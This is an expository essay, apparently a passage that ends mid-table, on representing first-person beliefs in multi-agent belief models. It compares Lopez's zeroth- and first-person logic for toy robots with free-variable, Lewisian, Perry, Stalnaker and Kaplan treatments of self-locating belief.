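# First-person logic and the agent variable in multi-agent belief models

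## The dispute over "my sensor sees red"

A multi-agent belief model formally describes what each of several agents believes about its surroundings and about the other agents. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a player in a game. Logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists all build such models, and all of them find it hard to represent the beliefs that an agent has about itself and would report with the word "I". One proposal is to give the agent a separate first-person logic for these beliefs. Another is to keep ordinary logic and add a variable, X, for whichever agent is doing the reasoning.

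Adele Lopez argued for the separate logic in a 2024 post, *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, using an example about robots. A simple, hand-coded robot has a sensor that detects red light. Its programmer has given it a set of possible situations, some symbols with fixed meanings, and the ability to combine those symbols into statements and judge them. When three such robots share a world, some of their sensors may detect red light while others do not. A robot might then know exactly which world it is in, including the state of every sensor, but not which of the three robots it is, so it could not tell whether "my sensor sees red" is true.

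The three robots, 1, 2 and 3, are in a world w where robots 1 and 2 see red and robot 3 does not.

### Beliefs as sets of worlds

Lopez starts from a standard account of meaning based on possible worlds. A possible world is a complete specification of how things are, but it does not mark which agent is "me". In a toy model, "complete" covers only what the model tracks, and Lopez's own worlds are snapshots of a small grid of coloured tiles. She suggests that one could convey the meaning of "a ball is red" without words by drawing every possible picture and pointing out those that contain a red ball. The meaning is the set of pictures pointed out. The statement is true in a world if that world belongs to the set, and false otherwise.

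If the model represents only whether each of the three sensors sees red, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, and w is one of them. Each ordinary statement about the sensors corresponds to a set of these worlds.

| Statement | Number of worlds (out of 8) where it holds | In w |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 sees red | 4 | true |
| Robot 2 sees red | 4 | true |
| Robot 3 sees red | 4 | false |
| At least one robot sees red | 7 | true |
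| Every robot sees red | 1 | false |

The same sets can describe what an agent knows or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), which traces the approach to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, explains it with a woman called Zoe who cannot see her yard. The yard contains a hen that clucks all the time and no dog, but if there were a dog, it would never bark. There are four possible worlds, because the yard may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog. The clucking rules out the two worlds without a hen, and nothing Zoe hears distinguishes the remaining two. These two worlds are her alternatives, the possibilities that her information leaves open. She knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one. She does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them does.

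Belief works the same way, except that beliefs can be false, so the actual world may not be among the believer's alternatives. Logicians write B₁φ for "robot 1 believes that φ", where the subscript identifies the believer. B₁φ is true when φ holds in all of robot 1's alternatives.

In a model with several agents, each agent has its own alternatives. Suppose each robot knows its own number and can read its own sensor but not the others'. In w, robot 1's alternatives are the four worlds where robot 1 sees red. Robot 2's are the four where robot 2 sees red, and robot 3's are the four where robot 3 does not. Robot 1 therefore believes that robot 1 sees red and has no opinion about what the other two see. If the three robots pooled their information, w would be their only remaining alternative.

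This version raises no problem, as Lopez grants, because a robot that knows which robot it is has no special difficulty with "my sensor". But the subscript in B₁ is the modeller's label, and the example relies on an unstated assumption that robot 1 knows the label is its own. Lopez's argument begins by dropping that assumption.

### Why no set of worlds fits

Suppose one of three robots does not know its number, and the meaning of "my sensor sees red" is supposed to be a set of worlds. There are three different candidates: the worlds where robot 1's sensor detects red light, those where robot 2's does, and those where robot 3's does. The robot would need to know which robot it is to choose among them.

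More information about the world does not help the robot choose. Once it has narrowed its alternatives down to w alone, it can check whether w belongs to any given set. It knows that robot 1 sees red and that robot 3 does not. It has no more facts of this kind to learn, yet it still cannot tell whether its own sensor sees red.

Philosophers knew the general point long before Lopez's robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a "Simple Picture" in which believing something means standing in a relation to a proposition, and propositions are true or false relative only to a whole world. Two inhabitants of one world who believe the same proposition must then both be right or both be wrong. Yet robots 1 and 3 could each believe "my sensor sees red", and only robot 1 would be right. The entry also repeats a comparison to someone who has a perfect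 map but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow. David Lewis's best-known case, from 1979, has the same structure, with two all-knowing gods in place of the robots.

So far the robot has not looked at its sensor. If it looks, knowing that the world is w, and the sensor shows no red, the robot must be robot 3. If the sensor shows red, the robot could be robot 1 or robot 2. In the world where all three robots see red, the reading would not rule out any of them. Lopez makes the general point that no law guarantees that an agent's sensor values are unique to it.

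Her case is stronger for the robot that has looked than for the one that has not. Robot 1 has read its sensor in w, so it has the best possible grounds for its belief that its sensor sees red. But it still cannot match that belief to "robot 1 sees red" or to "robot 2 sees red", so it cannot recognise either set of worlds as the belief's content. "At least one robot sees red" is no substitute, since robot 3 can correctly believe that too.

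To fix this, she lets such statements pick out sets of what she calls experiences, rather than sets of worlds. An experience is one complete combination of sensor readings. She also gives these statements new verdicts. A statement about the robot's own sensors is Here if the robot's current experience is in the set it picks out, and Absent otherwise. The verdict holds only for the robot doing the reasoning, and that robot may reach a different one later. In w, robots 1 and 2 judge "my sensor sees red" to be Here, and robot 3 judges it to be Absent. All three judge "robot 1 sees red" to be True.

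That contrast gives the post its title. A zeroth-person statement, such as "robot 1 sees red", has the same truth value for every agent in a given world, while a first-person statement can be true for one agent and false for another. "And", "or" and "not" are the same set operations in both logics. Lopez wants the robot to use first-person logic to reason about its own sensor signals, and zeroth-person logic to communicate with others and leave information for its later self. She also suggested, explicitly as speculation, an application to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in probability theory.

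The two logics are connected, because an experience also gives information about the world. If a robot knows nothing about its world or its number and then reads red, it can rule out exactly one of the eight worlds, the one in which no sensor sees red.

### The variable X and Lopez's reply

One commenter on the post did not see why any of this was necessary. The commenter suggested letting a variable X track "which agent am I", then writing `sensor_observes(X, red)` for "my sensor sees red" and `is_located_at(X, northwest)` for "I am in the northwest". Here and Absent would then just be True and False applied to statements that depend on X.

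How good this suggestion is depends on what a variable does. Like "X is an even number", `sensor_observes(X, red)` is true of some things and false of others, but has no truth value by itself. Replacing X with a name gives it one. In w, `sensor_observes(robot 1, red)` is true and `sensor_observes(robot 3, red)` is false. Adding a quantifier, such as ∃ ("some") or ∀ ("every"), also gives it a truth value. In w, ∃X `sensor_observes(X, red)` is true because some robot sees red, and ∀X `sensor_observes(X, red)` is false because not every robot does. Logicians call a variable bound when a quantifier or another operator governs it, and free otherwise.

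Lopez answered that the robot does not necessarily know which agent it is, so it cannot always replace X with its own name. She agreed that if it could always single itself out in the world, it would not need a first-person logic. But if X is a placeholder, nobody can judge the formula True or False until a quantifier binds X, and then the formula no longer means what the robot intended, and all the robots will agree on it. The example supports her. Robots 1, 2 and 3 all accept "some robot sees red" and reject "every robot sees red", so neither statement helps robot 3 distinguish itself from robot 1.

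Ordinary language has both indexicals and bound variables. An indexical is an expression such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, John and Mary both say "I am hungry", and "I" refers to John in his utterance and to Mary in hers. The word still has one fixed meaning in English, unlike an ambiguous word such as "bank". In "Every young boy thinks that he will go to school", on the natural reading, "he" is a bound variable, and it does not make the sentence express different things for different speakers. Lopez's complaint is in effect that X, once bound, behaves like this "he", while the robot needs something that behaves like "I".

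Some variables are not bound, though. According to the same entry, many theorists who work on pointing words such as "that", and on "he" accompanied by a gesture, stress how much these words resemble variables. If they are right, a variable can depend on context, and only binding removes that dependence. That helps the commenter, who proposed that the truth of the statement should depend on X and never put a quantifier in front of it.

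Lopez comes close to conceding this at the end of her reply, where she writes that the variable "almost works" if one interprets "True" and "False" a bit differently. But she had introduced Here and Absent to supply just such a different interpretation. The two sides therefore agree that in w, robots 1 and 2 should get one verdict on "my sensor sees red" and robot 3 the other. They disagree about whether ordinary logic already allows a verdict to vary in this way, or whether someone who uses X like this has adopted first-person logic under another name.

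Another commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that "my sensor" is an indexical like any other. On this view, a robot that says the words points at itself, as a person might point at a rock, and an outside observer can see which robot is pointing. Lopez replied that pointing to oneself takes as its reference point the very thing one is trying to identify. Suppose that only robot 1 speaks in world w. If the description of each world includes who is speaking, "the sensor of the speaking robot sees red" picks out a set of worlds, and an onlooker can check it without first-person logic. To conclude that its own sensor sees red, robot 1 must also believe that it is the robot now speaking, which is again a belief about itself. Lopez's reply therefore works for the robot's own reasoning, but it gives an onlooker no reason to adopt a second logic.

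### Content, inference and wiring

One problem with this exchange is that it mixes three questions, and a good answer to one may not be a good answer to the others.

One is about content, or what robot 1 believes when it believes that its own sensor sees red. Ninan (2013), in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, describes a tradition that characterises the content of a belief by a set of possibilities, and a split within it over what the possibilities are. Hintikka and Robert Stalnaker take them to be possible worlds, ways the universe might be. Lewis takes them to be ways an individual might be, which one can picture as world-agent pairs, called centered worlds, in which one agent in a possible world is marked. Lopez's experiences are a further candidate. The commenter's X also needs some account of content, because a formula has no meaning until somebody assigns it one.

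Inference raises separate questions. A robot that knows it is in w and reads no red should conclude that it is robot 3. One that reads red should conclude only that it is not robot 3. What rules permit these conclusions when the premises contain X, and do they permit everything that Lopez's first-person logic permits?

Suppose the designer wants each robot to brake whenever its own sensor sees red. All three robots can have the identical line `sensor_observes(X, red)` in memory. The remaining question is what connects the X in robot 1's memory to robot 1's sensor, and the resulting command to robot 1's wheels rather than robot 2's.

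## Whether a set of worlds can say which agent one is

The best-known arguments against the Simple Picture, on which believing something means believing a proposition about a whole world, come from stories John Perry and David Lewis told in the late 1970s. In one argument, somebody knows everything about the world and still lacks some knowledge. In the other, two people agree about the world but behave differently. The arguments are easy to confuse, and several replies work against only one of them.

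### The messy shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He then came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and this new belief seems to explain why he stopped. Perry argues that no proposition stated without "I" gives the same explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" explains his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Descriptions have the same problem. If he believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway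 store west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would still have to believe "I am that philosopher". He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, in which case the description would fit nobody, but "I am making a mess" would still be true.

Perry next tries de re belief, which is belief about a particular individual. A person can have such a belief about himself without realizing it. If there were mirrors at the ends of the counter, Perry might see his own reflection, take it for the messy shopper's, point and say "he is making a mess". He would then have a true belief about John Perry, but it would make him push his cart faster.

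Perry's last candidate is the closest to the commenter's variable X. On this view, the content of a belief is true or false only relative to a person and a time, so "I am making a mess" is true for Perry at that moment and false for the other shoppers. `sensor_observes(X, red)` varies between robots in the same way. Perry objects that the other shoppers can also believe that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry, and they do not search their carts. He might also believe it is true for the man in the mirror, without realizing that he is that man, and he still would not stop.

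Robot 3 can know that `sensor_observes(X, red)` is true when X is robot 1, so giving the formula a truth value that varies between agents is not enough. The model also has to distinguish a robot that accepts the formula with itself as X from one that only knows which values of X make it true.

### Two gods and a bear

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, removed the shopping and kept the ignorance. Two gods inhabit the same world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so cannot tell where they are viewing it from. His argument is short:

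1. Each god knows which world is his, so he knows every proposition that is true there.
2. Each god lacks some knowledge, because he does not know which mountain he lives on.
3. Therefore the knowledge he lacks is not knowledge of a proposition.

Critics object that this begs the question. Someone who thinks that all knowledge is knowledge of propositions will say that a god who cannot tell which mountain he is on does not know every proposition. Torre and Weber, in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?*, think the objection is a fair one against Lewis's wording, so they replace "every proposition" with all objective knowledge, meaning information that anyone could have from any standpoint. They also give a version without gods, in which Ani and Aren start out knowing nothing and each receives a book containing every truth about the world. If Ani could conclude "I am Ani" from the book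 and Aren could conclude "I am Aren", they would have reached different conclusions from the same evidence, and nothing in the book would justify the difference.

In an earlier case from Perry, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and still does not know who or where he is. Lewis grants that reading may help, since Lingens might learn that exactly one person is having a certain perceptual experience and that this person is Rudolf Lingens. But to use the information, he must believe that he himself is having that experience. Similarly, Robot 3 can work out its number from w and its sensor reading only if it already has a belief about its own sensor.

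The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a weakness in arguments of this kind. Real people can nearly always describe themselves in a way that fits nobody else, and they can then learn who they are from ordinary information. To rule this out, philosophers have imagined gods, paired amnesiacs and mirror-image universes, but intuitions about such cases are open to doubt. Robots 1 and 2 are a less exotic example. Their readings match, so neither can tell which of the two it is.

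The argument from difference works even when both agents know who they are and what is happening. In one such case, which Perry published in 1977, a bear attacks one of two hikers while the other looks on. The encyclopedia calls the victim John and the onlooker David. John curls up into a ball and David runs for help.

1. John and David differ in some important way in what they believe, and this is why one curls up and the other runs.
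2. They agree on every relevant proposition: the bear is attacking John, it is not attacking David, and so on.
3. Therefore the difference between them is not a difference in which propositions they believe.

Here nobody is missing any information, so the argument cannot be answered by finding some. The weight falls on the claim that belief explains the difference in behaviour. Torre and Weber support it with a principle: if someone's beliefs and desires explain an action, then another person with the same beliefs and desires will, other things being equal, do the same sort of thing. If David shares John's belief that the bear is attacking John, his desire that John not be mauled and his belief that curling up will save John, the principle implies that David will curl up too, which is absurd. (Some sceptics attribute the difference to what each man is able to do, a reply about the connection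 between belief and action.)

Torre and Weber also turn the two gods into a case of this kind. If each god finds out which mountain he lives on, neither is ignorant of anything and they agree about every proposition, but one thinks "I am on the tallest mountain" and the other thinks "I am on the coldest". The same can happen with the three robots. If each knows that the world is w and knows its own number, w is the only possible world for all three, yet robots 1 and 2 should brake and robot 3 should not.

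### Two repairs

Lewis replaces sets of worlds with properties as the contents of belief. He identifies a property with the set of all possible individuals that have it. On his account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. When the god on the tallest mountain finds out where he lives, he ascribes to himself the property of living there, which the other god lacks. Lewis calls this belief de se, or belief about oneself as oneself.

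Lewis wanted a single theory to cover beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world. On his account, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Each set of worlds corresponds to exactly one such property, so replacing sets of worlds with properties loses nothing. It also adds properties that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack. In the robot model, eight worlds with three robots each give 24 possible robots. "My sensor sees red" picks out the 12 whose sensors see red. No set of worlds corresponds to those 12, because in most worlds some robots' sensors see red and others' do not. In *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, Lewis (1983) counts possible individuals like these as a believer's alternatives, so a robot that knows only that it is in w has one world left but three alternatives.

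Lewis's account also avoids Perry's objection to contents that are true relative to a person. The other shoppers believe that Perry has the property of making a mess, but they do not ascribe it to themselves. Lewis puts the "self" into the relation of believing, so he does not need a further belief to supply it.

Perry's own repair keeps ordinary propositions and distinguishes what a person believes from the belief state in which the person believes it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state and can be expected to look in their own cart, but each believes a different proposition, because each belief is about a different person. Conversely, a bystander can believe what Perry believes, that John Perry is making a mess, without being in the state that would make the bystander look in a cart. A person's belief state and situation together determine which proposition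 the person believes, so a change of situation can change the belief even if the state stays the same. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes in the same belief states in which he fell asleep twenty years earlier, and so has a new set of beliefs, mostly false.

On Lewis's account of the bear case, John and David have beliefs with different contents. John ascribes to himself the property of being under attack, and David ascribes to himself the property of watching an attack. On Perry's account, they believe the same proposition, but John believes it in an "I am being attacked" state and David believes it in a "he is being attacked" state.

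Lewis wants the difference in the content because he thinks we assign contents to beliefs in order to describe states of the head and what those states cause. Two matching heads should therefore get the same content. He borrows Perry's character Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every respect relevant to this belief, yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. Lewis can give both beliefs the same content, the property of being Hume, because both men ascribe it to themselves and only Hume has it. Perry gets the same result from belief states, which he also uses to explain action.

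So the choice matters less than it might seem. Torre and Weber point out that if "content" means whatever explains a person's reasoning and behaviour, then Perry's contents are pairs of a belief state and a proposition, and only John Perry can have the pair that made him stop. On their analysis, any account that handles these cases must either let a content's truth value vary between people in the same world or deny that everyone can share that content. Lewis takes the first option and Perry, on this reading, takes the second.

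Both repairs give the commenter's free variable a role. On Lewis's account, `sensor_observes(X, red)` expresses a property, and a robot with that belief ascribes the property to itself. On Perry's account, the formula labels a belief state that robots 1 and 2 share, and the value of X determines whether the robot in that state believes "robot 1 sees red" or "robot 2 sees red".

### Hesperus and Phosphorus

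Some sceptics deny that any repair is needed. They compare these cases with an older puzzle about identity from the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient names Hesperus, for the evening star, and Phosphorus, for the morning star, both refer to Venus. Someone who does not know this can rationally believe that Hesperus is a planet and that Phosphorus is not. The usual explanation is that the person thinks of Venus in two ways, or in Frege's terms attaches two senses to it, not that the truth about Venus varies from person to person.

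Magidor argues in "The Myth of the De Se" that Lewis's examples give no better reason to abandon contents that are sets of worlds than familiar puzzles about two names for one thing. She supposes that Lingens's library has a book containing every truth about Hesperus. Lingens could read all of it and still not know whether Phosphorus is a planet. His failure to learn "I am Lingens" from his own biography could be the same problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever similarly change the supermarket example so that the shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman.

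This is a reply to the argument from ignorance. The god on the tallest mountain does not know that he is the god on the tallest mountain, and Perry did not know that he was the messy shopper, so each fails to recognise one individual under two guises. The bear case involves no such failure, because John knows that he is John and David knows that he is David. The same is true of the gods once they have found out who they are.

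Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, argue that the reply is incomplete even for ignorance. They say that objective information alone can remove ordinary ignorance of an identity. Suppose a maintenance log records that unit A17 sees red, and none of the three robots knows which robot that is. All three can find out from the message "unit A17 is robot 1". No single message of this kind can give each robot its own number. Robot 3 can learn its number from "only robot 3 fails to see red", but only after it has read its own sensor and formed a belief about itself.

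They add that other people can share an ordinary identity puzzle. Susan, a fellow shopper, could have all of Perry's beliefs about Clark Kent and Superman, and could learn just what he learns when he finds out that they are one man. It is harder to say what Susan would have to learn to share Perry's discovery that he himself is making a mess. She already believed that Perry was making a mess, and if she came to believe that she herself was making one, she would be wrong.

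Torre and Weber acknowledge a complication for this defence. Many ways of thinking of ordinary objects already contain an indexical, as when someone thinks of a star as "the bright one I can see over there", so an objective message may not resolve puzzles about those objects either. They take this to show that indexical belief enters into many of Frege's cases, not that it raises no problem of its own.

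The encyclopedia's verdict is more favourable to Magidor. If some theory of propositions handles Hesperus and Phosphorus, it may handle "I" as well, and then Lewis was wrong to think first-person cases force a change in the contents of belief. But a theory that solves Frege's puzzle by allowing different ways of believing the same proposition still needs a first-person way, distinct from those associated with "John Perry" or "that man". The sceptics' objection therefore damages Lewis's view much more than Perry's, because Perry already treated belief states as ways of believing.

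### Worlds that differ only in who is who

Stalnaker holds that any uncertainty about who one is must also be uncertainty about which world is actual. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, which reconstructs and criticises his view, explains how this lets contents remain sets of worlds. In the case of the two gods, it requires adding a second world. Since the gods know everything else, this world can differ from theirs only in which god is where.

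Stojanovic (2001), in *For Whom is the Problem of the Essential Indexical a Problem?*, gives a simple example of such worlds. In one, Brian is smart and taller than Bill, who is not smart. In the other, Bill is smart and taller than Brian, who is not smart. A description that mentions no particular individual, such as "somebody smart is taller than somebody who is not", is true in both worlds. Only a proposition about Brian or Bill in particular can be true in one and false in the other.

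Now call the two gods A and B, and give each of two worlds a different arrangement.

| World | On the tallest mountain | On the coldest mountain |
|---|---|---|
| W | A | B |
| V | B | A |

Suppose that W is the actual world. Each god knows everything that can be said without singling out A or B, so his alternatives are W and V. When A says "I am on the tallest mountain", the sentence is about A, and it is true in W but not in V. A does not know it because he has not ruled out V. For the same reason, B does not know "I am on the coldest mountain", which is also true only in W. The gods are therefore ignorant only of which of these worlds is actual, and if they find out where they live, each of them rules out V.

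The method also works for the robots. If the three machines are called a, b and c, and 1, 2 and 3 are treated as numbers painted on them, there are six ways to assign the numbers, so the old world w becomes six worlds. Machine a has each number in two of them. Before a reads its sensor, "my sensor sees red" is true in four worlds and false in two. Reading red rules out the two worlds where a has the number 3, and a still cannot tell whether it is robot 1 or robot 2, which is the right answer. The full model grows from 8 worlds to 48.

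Lewis had anticipated this defence and thought it failed. Even if both W and V are possible, he says, and the god on the tallest mountain knows that his world is W, there are still two mountains in W where he might be living. He knows the proposition he would express by "I am on the tallest mountain", because he knows every proposition that is true in W. But he does not know that his sentence expresses that proposition. For all he knows, he is B, in which case the same words would express something false.

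To resist this, Stalnaker has to reject Lewis's stipulation. In his models, a believer's alternatives may include many worlds, but the believer can be only one individual in each. This rule excludes Lewis's god, who has W among his alternatives twice, once as A and once as B. On Stalnaker's view, a god who knew that his world was W would also know which god he was, so Lewis's two gods are impossible. Lopez's robot is impossible for the same reason, and the modeller has to redescribe it as a robot that is uncertain which of six worlds is actual.

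How serious a problem this is depends on whether someone could know their location, number and other features and still be uncertain which individual they are. The article on Stalnaker's models finds the impossibility of the gods plausible. Torre and Weber describe a related position on which each person knows without evidence that he is that very individual. They accept that, given this assumption, a god who learned that the world is W could tell where he lives. Lewis's example depends on denying the assumption. For a robot, the assumption looks more like a decision by the designer than something the robot knows, because somebody has to arrange for machine a's sentences to be about a.

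Stojanovic tries to fill this gap by adding another individual to the proposition. In another of Perry's examples, a lost hiker knows that she should take the Mt. Tallac trail and suddenly realises that it is the trail in front of her. Stojanovic first considers the proposition that the hiker is looking at the Mt. Tallac trail at 6 p.m. The hiker might have believed this at 5:57 and then lost track of time, so the proposition cannot explain why she starts walking at six. Stojanovic therefore includes the particular event of looking, which did not exist at 5:57. This rules out the earlier belief, but Stojanovic recognises that a neuroscientist watching the event on a brain scan might also have a belief about it, so the hiker's belief would have to differ from the neuroscientist's in some further way.

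Stalnaker's approach also makes reports of belief harder to interpret. Suppose Lingens is hungry but thinks he may be Perry, in a world where Perry is hungry and Lingens has eaten. In that world, Lingens believes that Lingens is not hungry. The real Lingens lacks this belief, but because he cannot rule out that world, he does not believe that Lingens lacks it. Stalnaker accepts the principle that people who lack a belief believe that they lack it, and here it fails if "Lingens" simply names the man. The principle still holds in a language whose only term for a person is "I". To preserve it for names, Stalnaker would have to interpret them, in such reports, through the believer's own way of thinking of himself, which other people may be unable to grasp. The article presents this as a difficulty rather than a refutation.

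Adding worlds does not answer the argument from difference, whatever one decides about the gods. One can add a world in which the bear attacks David while John looks on, but both hikers have already ruled it out. They are left with the same worlds, yet one curls up and the other runs. Stalnaker can distinguish them because his models also mark, in each of a believer's alternatives, the individual the believer might be. The mark is on John in John's alternatives and on David in David's. Stalnaker uses these marks to describe the believer's state but leaves them out of the content, which is why the encyclopedia tentatively groups his account with Perry's. A modeller can likewise keep sets of worlds as contents, but still has to record which agent is "me" for each believer.

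## What makes a formula with X true or false

Lopez objects that `sensor_observes(X, red)` has no truth value until a quantifier binds X. The objection holds on some readings of the formula but not on others. The formula, shortened here to `sees(X, red)`, can be read in four ways. The table gives the verdict for each reading in world w, where robots 1 and 2 see red and robot 3 does not.

| Reading | Formula | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
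|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some robot sees red | `∃X sees(X, red)` | true | true | true |
| Every robot sees red | `∀X sees(X, red)` | false | false | false |
| Robot 1 sees red | `sees(robot 1, red)` | true | true | true |
| X stays free, and each robot is its own X | `sees(X, red)` | true | true | false |

Only a formula with a free variable gives the truth values that both sides want for "my sensor sees red". A sentence without one, such as "The robot nearest the door sees red", is either true for all three robots or false for all three, and combining such sentences with "and", "or" and "not" doesn't change this. Lopez's objection rules out all of these sentences. It also rules out having each robot replace X with its own name, because a robot may not know its name.

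The objection does not rule out using a free variable. Logicians routinely evaluate formulas with a free variable, called open formulas, and only have to state the variable's value.

### Truth under an assignment

An assignment is a function that gives each variable a value. The values here are robots, so if X is the only variable, there are three assignments in w. `sees(X, red)` is true when X is robot 1 or robot 2 and false when X is robot 3.

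The rules for quantifiers rely on truth under an assignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* gives the usual rule for ∀: a formula beginning with ∀X is true under an assignment if the rest of it is true under every assignment that differs from that one at most in the value of X. For ∃X, one such assignment is enough. To evaluate `∃X sees(X, red)` in w, one therefore evaluates the open formula `sees(X, red)` with robots 1, 2 and 3 as values of X. The results are true, true and false, so the quantified formula is true.

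Lopez's objection may sound right because logicians who call a formula true in a model without mentioning an assignment usually mean that it is true under all assignments. The encyclopedia's entry follows this convention, which lets "x + y = y + x" serve as a law of arithmetic. Under it, `sees(X, red)` amounts to "every robot sees red", which is useless to a robot reporting on its own sensor. A designer who uses X for "I" therefore has to exempt X from the convention. The robot must also never infer `∀X sees(X, red)` from `sees(X, red)`, since in w the premise is true for robot 1 and the conclusion is false.

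With assignments available, one can define the meaning of an open formula φ whose only free variable is X:

⟦φ⟧ = the set of all pairs (w, a) such that φ is true in world w when X has the value a.

Each member of this set is a world-agent pair. `sees(X, red)` is true at 12 of the robot model's 24 pairs, including (w, robot 1) and (w, robot 2) but not (w, robot 3). *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023) defines the "truth set" of a formula in the same way. Even its simplest symbols stand for sets of pairs. For example, the symbol for "is a logician" stands for the set of all pairs (w, a) in which a is a logician in w.

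If X does not occur free in a formula, the formula's set contains either all of a world's pairs or none of them. For example, `sees(robot 1, red)` also holds at 12 pairs, but these make up four complete worlds, and only eight of them are among the 12 for `sees(X, red)`. Lopez's first-person statements are thus the ones whose sets contain only some of the pairs from at least one world, and her zeroth-person statements are the rest. Both kinds belong to the same logic, and one formula can combine them, as in "my sensor sees red and robot 3's does not".

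Her verdicts Here and Absent also fit. Each world-agent pair determines one experience, namely the readings that the agent's sensors have in that world. So one can replace the set of experiences that a first-person statement picks out with the set of all pairs whose agent has one of those experiences. Robot a in world w then judges the statement Here exactly when it is true at (w, a), and Absent exactly when it is false there. "And", "or" and "not" carry over unchanged. The commenter was right, then, to call Here and Absent a special case of True and False. (The replacement does not always work in reverse, because two robots can have the same experience.)

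Ordinary inference also works when formulas are evaluated at pairs. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true at every pair where all its premises are true. If a robot knows it is in w and reads no red, only one pair remains and it can infer `X = robot 3`, but if it reads red, two pairs remain and it can infer only `X ≠ robot 3`.

The formula `sees(X, red)`, or "my sensor sees red", can be treated as a complete sentence that is true of some robots and not others. Someone might object that the sentence has a gap in it, and that truth at a pair is not real truth. But "robot 1 sees red" is also true in some worlds and false in others, and Lopez does not think that it has a gap where the name of a world should go. The logician Arthur Prior came to a similar view about time. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "Socrates is sitting down" is complete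 as it stands, and is true at some times and false at others, rather than having the date and time as part of the proposition, as in a diary entry.

### Who supplies the value of X

An assignment can give X any value. The definition doesn't require that value to be robot 1 when robot 1 is reasoning, so the commenter needs a further rule. The philosopher David Kaplan's theory of indexicals, published in 1989, provides one.

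Kaplan distinguishes the context in which someone uses a sentence from the content the sentence has in that context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on indexicals, each of his contexts has at least an agent, a time, a location and a possible world. The content of "I" in a context is the agent of that context. When robot 1 is the agent, the content of "my sensor sees red" is that robot 1's sensor sees red. When robot 3 is the agent, the content is that robot 3's sensor sees red. The sentence has the same "character" for both robots, which is the rule that determines its content in each context. The corresponding rule for X assigns it the agent of the context as its value.

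This rule works even if the agent does not know who it is. "I" refers to the speaker whatever she intends and whether or not she points at herself. Kaplan's theory does not even require anyone to speak, and "I utter nothing" is true in some of his contexts. The formula `sees(X, red)` can therefore be true or false for a robot that does not know its number. The robot's ignorance, which Lopez stressed, may prevent it from finding out whether the formula is true, but does not show that the formula is neither true nor false. Suppose robot 3 knows that the world is w and has not looked at its sensor. Three pairs remain possible for it, and the formula is true at two of them, so it should suspend judgement, just as Zoe does about the dog in her yard.

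Kaplan calls a sentence true in a context if its content there is true in the world of that context. Times and locations aside, a context is just a world-agent pair, and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of contexts in which φ is true. His theory also gives verdicts that this set leaves out, because one can take the content from one context and evaluate it in a different world. This matters for a sentence such as "my sensor might not have seen red". When robot 1 uses it in w, X stays fixed on robot 1 while the world varies, and the sentence is true because robot 1 sees no red in some other world. ("Believes that" may have to vary X as well.)

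On Kaplan's account, robots 1 and 3 express different propositions when they use the same formula, but under the definition of ⟦φ⟧ the formula has one meaning, which is true at one pair and false at another. David Lewis argued in 1980 that this difference is not deep, and he saw no theoretical reason to prefer either method. We can let a sentence's meaning vary with the context, or give it a single meaning that determines a truth value once the context and the circumstances are both fixed.

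X still differs from "I" because its value may not exist in the world where the formula is evaluated. Kaplan's formal language contains ordinary variables, which get their values from an assignment, and a special term for "I", which gets its value from the context. He stipulates that the agent of a context exists in the world of that context, so "I exist" is true in every context and counts as a logical truth, although the agent might never have existed. `exists(X)` has no such guarantee if some robots are missing from some worlds, because an assignment can give X a missing robot as its value. *An Egocentric Logic of De Dicto and De Re Knowing Who*, by Epstein, Naumov and Tao, uses models in which agents can be absent from some states of the world, and evaluates formulas only at pairs of a state and an agent present in it. X needs the same restriction to behave like "I".

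### The same statements without a variable

One can also drop X and evaluate statements directly at an agent, as Prior proposed in "Egocentric Logic" (1968). He called a logic "egocentric" if its statements express properties of agents instead of worlds. In such a logic, "is a philosopher and is not a logician" is a complete statement, true of some agents and false of others. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern later evaluated statements at an agent and a world together, and called sentences with the subject left out "relative sentences".

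Epstein and colleagues illustrate the idea with the party game Mafia. In one state of a three-player game, player a is the mafia and has secretly chosen b as the next victim. "Is victim" is true at b and false at a and c. "Somebody is the victim" is true at all three players, and "everybody is the victim" is false at all three. Red light in w works the same way.

A language of this kind for the robots can start with the statement `red`, which is true at (w, a) if a's sensor detects red in w. Further operators bring in the other robots. Suppose that some robots monitor others, so that the operators have a relation to use. In the table, φ(Y) is the translation of φ with Y in place of X.

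| Without X | True of me if | With X |
|---|---|---|
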